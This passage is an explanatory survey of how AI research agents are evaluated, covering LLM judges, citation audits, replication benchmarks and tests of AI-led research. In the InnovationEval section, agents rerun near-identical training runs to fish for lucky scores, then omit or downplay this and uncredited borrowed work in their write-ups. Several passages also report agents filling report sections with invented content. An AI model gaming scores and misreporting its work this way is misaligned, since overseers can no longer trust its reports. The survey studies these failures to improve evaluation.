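A judge can still rank reports correctly despite the remaining errors on single criteria. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, both when a report meets a criterion and when it doesn't. A report that meets 80% of the criteria then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% on average, and one that meets 40% scores 42%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the better report still scores higher on average. This reasoning fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems, for example because it is more lenient towards fluent writing.

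Some criteria are also harder to apply than others. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to reports from three research systems. The two models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing the right items.

### Own-family bias and changes of judge

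A judge may favour reports from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. The evidence on research reports is less direct. In DRBench Pro, Claude's lead shrank when Kimi, rather than Claude, built the test cases. But the judge was a Gemini model, so the result suggests bias in how the test was built rather than in the judging.

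A change of judge in DeepResearch Bench provides a small check on the judging. On 11 May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because Google had announced it would deprecate the Gemini model. The first column of scores below comes from Du and colleagues, and the second from the official leaderboard as reproduced in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*.

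| Research system | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.88 | 49.98 | +1.10 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 | +0.86 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 | +0.80 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 | +0.98 |

Gemini's lead over OpenAI grew from 1.90 points to 2.14 after the switch, but it should have shrunk if each judge favoured its own family. This is some evidence against a large bias in this pair of judges, though it covers only four systems and we can infer little from it about other judges.

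The new judge also ranked the four systems in the same order as the old one. But the two judges' scores are not interchangeable. A new system could appear to improve on an older one by a point just because a different model graded it.

Papers can also use a different judge from the official one. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a study of how to train research agents, graded its DeepResearch Bench reports with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between its scores and those on the official leaderboard could therefore come from the judges as well as the systems.

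Even with the same judge, scores vary. Meituan acknowledges that unchanged text can receive different verdicts on the same criterion.

### Making grading more dependable

The most useful way to improve a judge's accuracy is to give it something definite to check. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reference material raised judges' accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when they had to decide whether the final answer to a long analysis was correct. For reports, *Time to REFLECT* tried rubrics with four judges and found that they helped all four. A rubric helped most when Gemini 3.1 Pro marked only the edited part of a report, raising its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9%.

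Repeating a judgment helps less. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over three to five verdicts from the same judge brought modest gains on research reports, and that further votes added little. Voting evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Judges from different companies are a better check on one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar accuracy on single criteria, but their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average. An evaluator can therefore use two of them to apply every criterion and have a person review the disagreements. At the agreement rate in *Autorubric*, that person would review about a fifth of the verdicts. For direct comparisons, the evaluator should also show each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

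Scores stay comparable over time only if the judge stays the same. Evaluators should name the judge's exact model and prompt, and keep the reports so they can regrade them all when the judge changes.

Evaluators can also plant errors in their own reports to estimate how many real ones a judge misses. If a judge finds 30 of 50 planted errors, it detects about 60%. If it then checks another set of reports and a person confirms that 12 of the errors it flags are real, those reports probably contain about 20. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones, so it helps to copy them from mistakes people have found in earlier reports.

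## Audits of claims and citations in finished reports

An audit measures citation support by checking, for every claim, whether the cited source contains what the report attributes to it. Opening the sources reveals errors such as two swapped citation numbers, which a judge reading the whole report can easily miss. DeepResearch Bench includes a simple measure of citation support, and later audits examine citations in more detail.

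### From a report to a set of verdicts

The auditor is usually a language model, with people checking a sample of its verdicts. It works in four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims. "Sales doubled because prices fell" contains two, the doubling and its cause.
2. Match each claim to its citation.
3. Open the source and extract the text.
4. Mark the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the source doesn't settle the matter either way.

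Here is an invented example, a report on heat pumps in a fictional town called Norbridge. It makes five claims and lists three sources.

| Claim in the invented report | Citation | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbridge installed 1,200 heat pumps in 2025 | Council report | The same figure | Supported |
| That was 40% more than in 2024 | Council report | A rise of 14% | Contradicted |
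| Most owners have lower bills | Manufacturer's guide | Nothing about bills | Unsupported |
| The average household saves £300 a year | Newspaper article | Savings of "up to £300" | Unsupported |
| The council will offer grants until 2028 | None | The council report confirms it | Supported, but uncited |

Only one of the four citations is accurate, but a quick check would find nothing wrong because all three links work and lead to pages about heat pumps.

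Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turn such verdicts into scores using two grids, each with a row for every claim and a column for every source. One grid records which sources the report cites for each claim, and the other records which sources actually support it. For the Norbridge report, three of their eight measures come out as follows:

- Citation accuracy is the share of citations that hold up: 1/4, or 25%.
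- Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of times any listed source supports any claim: 1/2, or 50%.
- The rate of unsupported statements is the share of relevant claims that no listed source supports: 3/5, or 60%.

The other measures cover padding, unused or redundant sources, and one-sided or overconfident answers to debate questions. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to public search and research products. These were the results for the research modes:

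| Research mode | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

(The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.)

The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. Perplexity's average answer had about seven relevant statements and six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations are correct. But if 97.5% of relevant statements lack support, only about one relevant statement in every six answers is supported. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge labeled irrelevant, which seems unlikely.

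Citation accuracy is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the judge. In 100 checks, GPT-5's judgments of whether the cited source supported the claim had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments.

### Claims that carry no citation

Many audits would skip the claim about Norbridge's grants because it has no citation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to check such claims too in *DEER*, a benchmark first released in December 2025. In their example, one sentence about solar cells cites a source for laboratory efficiencies above 45%, and the next attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors without a citation. A language model identifies that the second sentence depends on the first and checks its claim against the first sentence's source. It can also use citations from earlier paragraphs.

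The passage ends with the claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. No earlier sentence cites a source for this, so DEER labels the claim as unsourced and doesn't test whether it is true. ReportBench, another benchmark, does check uncited statements against the web, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

Each stage of an automatic audit introduces errors. In its cheaper configuration, DEER's software found 91% of the claims that experts had identified. Its F1 score was 79% for separating checkable claims from the rest and 87% for judging whether the evidence supported a claim.

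On 50 report-writing tasks, models without search scored between 1.1 and 2.3 out of 10 for the integrity of their information, while OpenAI's deep research scored 7.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.9 with ordinary search but 6.0 in its deep research setup. However, search slightly lowered scores for analytical soundness, from 5.7 to 5.1 for Claude and from 6.2 to 6.1 for GPT-5.2. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make a report's argument less clear.

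### Working links and unsupported facts

Audits from 2026 find that leading models now mostly cite real, relevant pages, but that those pages often don't support the facts attributed to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. The share of cited facts that the source supported was much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

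Support rates fell as agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute this to information overload. The rates may also have fallen because an agent limited to two calls sticks to simple facts from a page it has just read.

The scoring was strict, since a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a fact failed if the judge was uncertain. The judge that rated relevance was given only 5,000 characters of each source, less than two printed pages. If the judge that checked factual support was given the same shortened text, it would have failed some accurate citations of long documents.

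*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found much less outright failure among 4,863 citations from three open-weight models answering biomedical questions. Only 0.7% were invented. Of the real citations, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one judge and 10.6% according to another. One model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the article it cited was a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

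The support rate depends heavily on whether an audit counts partial support. Jeong's first judge found that 37% of the real citations fully supported their claims and another 47% partly did, so counting partial support raises the rate from 37% to 84%. Differences in how audits treat partial support make it unsafe to compare models across them.

### Invented references and poor sources

A link that doesn't open may lead to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two by checking the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for a saved copy. In reports from OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% of links failed and 3.5% had no saved copy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. The archive is incomplete, so some links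 counted as invented may once have worked.

These were 2025 systems, and broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while writing, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also doesn't check whether a page supports the claim, so it would pass the eye study.

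Invented references also reach published work, including professional reports. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimates there were about 146,000 in 2025 preprints and journal articles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) used automatic screening and manual checks to confirm 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers. Most suspicious-looking references were ordinary mistakes or legitimate variants, so a count without manual checks could be far too high. Neither figure shows how many invented references came from deep research systems.

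A reference can be real but irrelevant to the report that cites it. *BizSage* (2026) checked the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several research agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system ran this comparison, and their own system had no invented references.

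Search engines that write answers also cite pages that other language models wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that such pages make up about 16% of the sources cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. The choice of sources depends only partly on the model. When *SourceBench* (2026) paired DeepSeek models with different search tools, a better tool improved the sources more than extra reasoning did.

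### Where the reports go wrong

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, by researchers at the Chinese phone maker Oppo, studies how agents come to write unsupported claims, which citation scores don't show. It introduces FINDER, a harder version of DeepResearch Bench with 100 tasks and 419 checklist items, and DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure built from about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories for the list, and human experts refined them over several rounds.

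The six most common types account for 76% of the failures:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 18.95% | An essay gives a private investor's "audited" annual return as 30.2%, though such records are generally not public |
| Too little outside information | 16.30% | A review of research from 2016 to 2025 relies mostly on papers from 2015 or earlier |
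| Shallow analysis | 11.09% | A report mentions a simulation of uncertainty but gives no probability distributions or confidence intervals |
| Wrong form or style | 10.73% | The user wants a feature matrix and performance benchmarks but gets something like a blog review |
| Misunderstood request | 10.55% | The user wants a ranking of ten quantum-network research groups but gets a method for making one |
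| Missing verification | 8.72% | A report states that its author has cross-checked every reference, but several links are dead |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't mean that 19% of reports, or 19% of claims, were invented.

FINDER's prompts may encourage agents to invent material. One task requires interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent with a search engine can't conduct. Another requires a review of 20 years of research using bibliometric databases. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters, found that it couldn't get the data, and filled in the chapters anyway. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents fill gaps from memory when a report's structure calls for material they haven't found. Agents may invent less when given ordinary requests that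 are possible to fulfill.

Some of the "invented" content may also be real. The paper reproduces one of the failure analyses that the models used when sorting errors. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro labels "Obsidian Bases", a database feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as fabricated software, but Obsidian released a feature with that name in 2025. Gemini also treats events dated July 2025 as future events, although the paper appeared in December. A model that checks facts from memory can wrongly label recent developments as fabricated. Human experts later agreed well with a model's labels, but that check covered only the three broad groups of failure (reasoning, retrieval and generation) and reports from two agents.

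### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An agent that finds no evidence can admit it or guess. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess on factual questions they have to answer from memory. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one:

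hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers).

The launch paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The denominator for the hallucination rate is only the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions.

The test's main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard page, *All evaluations*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 46 and an accuracy of 68% in late 2026, which implies that 22% of its answers were wrong. The same page gives an index of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Their hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis's October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The rest of the table can be calculated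 from these figures, apart from rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable has the most knowledge, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort.

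A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined to answer nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

The test can't predict how much of a research report a model will invent, because a research agent can look things up. It is more relevant when a search finds nothing and the model either leaves a gap or fills it with invented material.

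### Errors that pass an audit

A faithful citation passes an audit even if the source is wrong or doesn't fit the question. In one of the Oppo cases, Gemini's agent estimated the Chinese market for the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains. It assumed the strips are replaced six times a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed railways. It also cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but didn't use it for the estimate. A citation check could pass the replacement figure even if the market estimate based on it is wrong.

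A report can also frame the question badly. One of the debate questions in DeepTRACE is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer can accept that premise and cite only accurate evidence for it. The share of answers to debate questions that presented only one side ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) examines another framing choice, the criteria that reports use to justify comparisons. An auditor can confirm the prices of two products without asking whether price was the right basis for choosing between them.

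When a report omits evidence, there is no claim for an auditor to check. Yu and colleagues describe agents that overlook a conflict between sources and rely on whichever source appeared early or most prominently. If a report cites three studies that favour a drug and leaves out a larger one that found no effect, every citation can still be accurate. To find the missing study, the auditor has to search the literature independently or use a list of expected content, such as DRBench Pro's.

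## Tests of research that needs data, code and experiments

When an agent calculates a figure from raw data or gets it from an experiment, an auditor can't look the figure up in a source and has to examine the code and sometimes repeat the study. Tests of this kind of work differ mainly in how much the agent has to decide for itself, from repeating a finished study to making a discovery.

### Rerunning published code

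CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent gets a paper's code and has to install its dependencies, run it, and answer questions about the results. This takes little original thought, but it is fiddly because old code often breaks when the libraries it uses have changed.

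In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the Princeton team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. Correcting grading errors raised the score to 95%, and the team announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. These are the scores before the corrections:

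| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole test compared with $169 for CORE-Agent. But the older Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The Princeton team doesn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models and hinder strong ones.

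The advantage doesn't appear in every test either. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, appeared to beat METR's default scaffolds on METR's tasks. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for a weak scaffold and have to try more than one scaffold.

The grading errors came from details that had seemed harmless. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Some questions were also ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid readings of them. One task was impossible, because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. (The two scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44, so the corrections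 added seven successes, although the post lists eight affected tasks.)

Nobody had noticed most of these problems when the best agents scored about 20%. As agents improve, faults in the test cause a growing share of the remaining recorded failures, and someone has to read each one to find them. Reviewing only failures can raise a score but never lower it, so an evaluator should also check some passes. The team has since released a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

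Even a perfect score would leave much of reproduction untested. The team kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, and the questions cover only selected results from each paper. Rerunning the code also can't show whether the original analysis was sound, because an agent that correctly runs code containing a mistake will reproduce the mistake.

### Rebuilding a study from its paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task by withholding the original code. The agent reads one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, then writes its own code and runs the experiments. A rubric breaks each replication into smaller and smaller parts, so the agent can earn partial credit without reproducing the paper's main result.

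Each agent had twelve hours to replicate a paper, according to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*. Grading a single attempt by hand can take an expert dozens of hours, so OpenAI used an LLM judge that cost about $66 per paper. The judge's grades had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades.

The best agent at launch, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. Scale AI reports that people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours. That figure is the best of three attempts on only three of the papers, so it somewhat overstates their performance. The agents wrote plans with many steps but couldn't carry them out.

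The highest recent score, 63.5%, is hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* gives it for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the only one it lists. The score may come from a simpler version of the test that grades the code without requiring the experiments to work, so it would be unsafe to conclude that agents' performance has tripled since 2025.

A newer project, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) from the company Inherent Laboratories, tried to improve how an agent approaches a replication. It uses 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. The company trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to direct Codex, which did the programming using GPT-5.5, a model with an estimated 5 trillion parameters. The pair did better than Codex alone. Faraday is unlikely to be the better programmer, so the gain probably comes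 from how it decides what to try when the instructions leave gaps, though the extra computation from a second model may also contribute.

### Improving a score in competition with experts

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, consists of seven machine learning engineering problems. Each comes with a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and a program that scores new attempts. One problem is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same problems under the same conditions.

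With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, the agents levelled off after about two hours while people kept improving. A person has to spend much of the first two hours understanding the problem, while an agent is already trying out solutions.

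That result describes the models of late 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles later results from METR's logs, counting each run simply as a success or a failure:

| Model | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

RE-Bench originally used a graded score, so these figures can't be compared directly with the human results. The figures also come from few runs. The one for Opus 4.6, 0.9744, matches 38 successes in 39 runs. Even so, RE-Bench has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models, and the two-hour plateau is not good evidence of a limit on current agents.

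A scoring program makes research much easier for an agent, because the agent can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score without knowing in advance which idea is good. Google and Harvard researchers built this approach into a system called Empirical Research Assistance, which uses a language model to search through many versions of a scientific program. Switzerland Omics' *AI as a horizontal layer* (2026) describes the system as improving software "against defined quality scores", which somebody still has to define.

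### From a dataset to a finished paper

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, directly measured how well success on simple research carries over to harder research. Their system, data-to-paper, takes a dataset and its description and leads language models through 17 steps, from exploring the data and choosing a hypothesis to writing the analysis code and drafting each section of a paper. Software checks each step's output, and at some steps a second model also reviews it. A full run on the simpler datasets took about an hour.

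The researchers then checked the papers' code, statistics and text by hand. The version by Ifargan and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI* gives results for five datasets. For the first three, the system chose its own question, and for the other two it had to answer a published study's question.

| Dataset and question | Papers with serious errors, without human help |
|---|---|
| Health survey of 253,680 Americans | 1 of 5 |
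| Twitter interactions between members of Congress | 1 of 5 |
| Covid infections among health workers, in two linked files | 4 of 4 |
| Effect of a new treatment policy for newborns | 1 of 10, plus one smaller error |
| Depth of breathing tubes in children, fewer models to compare | 1 to 2 of 10 |
| Depth of breathing tubes in children, full comparison | 9 of 10 |

The system failed on the infection data because it merged the two files incorrectly or combined time intervals that should have stayed separate. Every later step then used distorted numbers. This kind of error is dangerous because the rest of the paper can look competent.

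The breathing-tube study is the most informative because the data and the question hardly changed. The system had to build several statistical models to predict how deep a tube should go, then compare them with standard formulas. Asking for more models raised the error rate from 10–20% to 90%.

That rise is much steeper than simple compounding predicts. If errors accumulated independently, as in the p^n formula, a system that succeeds on 80% to 90% of narrow tasks would fall to 10% only on a task equivalent to 10 to 22 of them. The full comparison was far less than 10 times as large as a narrow task. Ten runs per version give only rough rates, but it looks as if the broader task exceeded some limit, possibly the amount of text the models could handle at once. On the newborn dataset, Ifargan and colleagues had to remove irrelevant columns because the output sometimes became too long.

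People repaired the failures with little effort. About 15 short comments on the analysis and its interpretation were enough to get a sound paper from the infection data. For the full breathing-tube comparison, a few brief comments per run, usually on the code, were enough in all three runs the researchers tried. This worked because most failures came from a few decisive mistakes, but the reviewer had to be able to recognise a bad merge, as Ifargan and colleagues acknowledge.

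The unaided runs also relied on human work. The researchers refined the system's prompts and the dataset descriptions through pilot runs, rewriting whatever the models misunderstood. Vaguer descriptions could lead to more errors. They also restarted one run three times because the system had chosen a question too similar to earlier ones. So the success rate of 80% to 90% on simple tasks applies when somebody has carefully prepared the data and its description.

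The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. Newer models can handle far longer texts and write much better code, as the CORE-Bench results show. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, recall testing in January 2026 whether AI could collect data, analyse it and write an academic paper. It seemed a breakthrough, but by November the task felt "almost trivial" to them. The error rates from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current systems perform. It is still worth copying the method of keeping the data fixed and widening the question to see where the system starts to fail.

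### Inventing a method

In every test so far, a person supplied the research question, or the data largely determined it. InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, gives the agent a goal and lets it choose the method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text.

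GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had to improve on a strong existing method. Each agent had to find ideas, program them, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. People had recently solved the same problem with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access during the test.

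Owen and Bye expressed each result as a share of the improvement that people had achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and some of its gain came from changes outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye counted only the permitted changes and compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

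Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so repetition eventually produces a high one. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. The logs show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

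The write-ups were also misleading in subtler ways. They explained at length new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Few individual statements were false, so a reader would have had to check the logs to find out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

Owen and Bye also tested whether lacking the idea was the agents' only problem. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning SDPO in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another run, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the agents also had trouble putting a known idea into practice.

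These results explain the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents did not find a comparable method, and a person would have to check all their work before using any of it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

The evidence is strong on honesty in reporting but weaker on ability, because it covers only one invention and compares Sol with a published success. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail, and Owen and Bye don't report how a typical researcher would do with the same equipment and no internet. A share of 15% therefore doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. The test also won't stay useful for long, because evaluators will need another recent discovery once newer models have been trained on text about SDPO.

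The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose training settings, select GPUs and run the script that post-trained a smaller model. If that claim is right, Sol could run a post-training process largely by itself, but it couldn't invent a better one in Epoch's test.

### Asking the original researchers

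Many research questions have no score like InnovationEval's. To evaluate work on such questions, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation, described in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*. They gave an agent the research question behind each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agent did its own study and wrote its own paper, which the original paper's authors then reviewed. They had already worked on the problem, so they could see weaknesses that a busy reviewer might miss.

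The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. The two research questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The engineering went well. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, produced a plausible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications.

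The authors nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little instead of going back. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused.

It isn't clear that more computing power would have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that computation isn't the bottleneck, and that an automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. Some researchers told *Nature* that a scaffold with stricter controls would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's team is still improving its scaffold. Two papers are also a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the agent's failure to go back resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that search agents commit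 to one direction too soon.

Ordinary peer review has given a more favourable result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, while the other two the team submitted did not reach the standard, according to Huxiu. The result shows that an AI-generated paper can meet a real standard, though a modest one, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

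### What a score can and can't replace

Agents have done best where software can show them whether they are succeeding. Within about two years, they had little room left to improve on RE-Bench and CORE-Bench, but the authors in the shadow evaluation rejected both papers. METR's recent tests fit the same pattern, as models designed new evaluations that its researchers considered useless.

InnovationEval fits it less well, because its agents also had a score. That score may have been less informative. A speed test on RE-Bench takes little time and gives a clear answer, while training a language model is slow and expensive, and random variation can hide a small improvement. An agent therefore can't try everything and has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether a good result is real. The score in this setting also tempted agents to collect lucky runs, whereas Kapoor's team did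 not see their agent exploit loopholes.

There is also evidence that agents are getting better at judgment. Hall and Myers built SnyderBench, which compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Study design may therefore no longer be the weak point in empirical social science, provided that somebody has picked the question.

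AI systems can sometimes interpret results, too. Robin, a system for biology research, generates hypotheses and analyses experimental data. Doctor Penguin's *Week 267* reports that Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to measure gene activity, and that the results pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible new target for treatment. The experiment was a sensible next step that no scoring program had prescribed. But one success doesn't show how many of Robin's other proposals produced nothing useful.

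## Workplace tasks judged by professional standards

When an employer assigns research, there is rarely an answer key or a scoring program, so someone with experience reads the result and decides whether the organisation can use it. Several groups now test AI systems in roughly this way, using tasks that people have been paid to do and judging the results against professional work.

OpenAI built one such test, GDPval, around 44 occupations. *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on everyday tasks for agents, describes how experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). But Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who wrote that article in February, saw little sign of a matching effect on the economy and decided to test whether AI could do parts of his own job.

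### Three tasks from one job

Ho chose tasks that he expected to be fairly hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a result as a success if he would use it in practice.

In one task, Claude Code had to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. It had access to the paper, the original site and a description of the graphs. The new site worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from GATE's. For example, it showed a much smaller rise in world output. A visitor who didn't know GATE would have had little reason to suspect that the predictions were wrong.

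Claude Opus 4.5 then had to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the topic, the survey questions and the results. The first draft contained no graphs and omitted some of the questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho responded with about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems and introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

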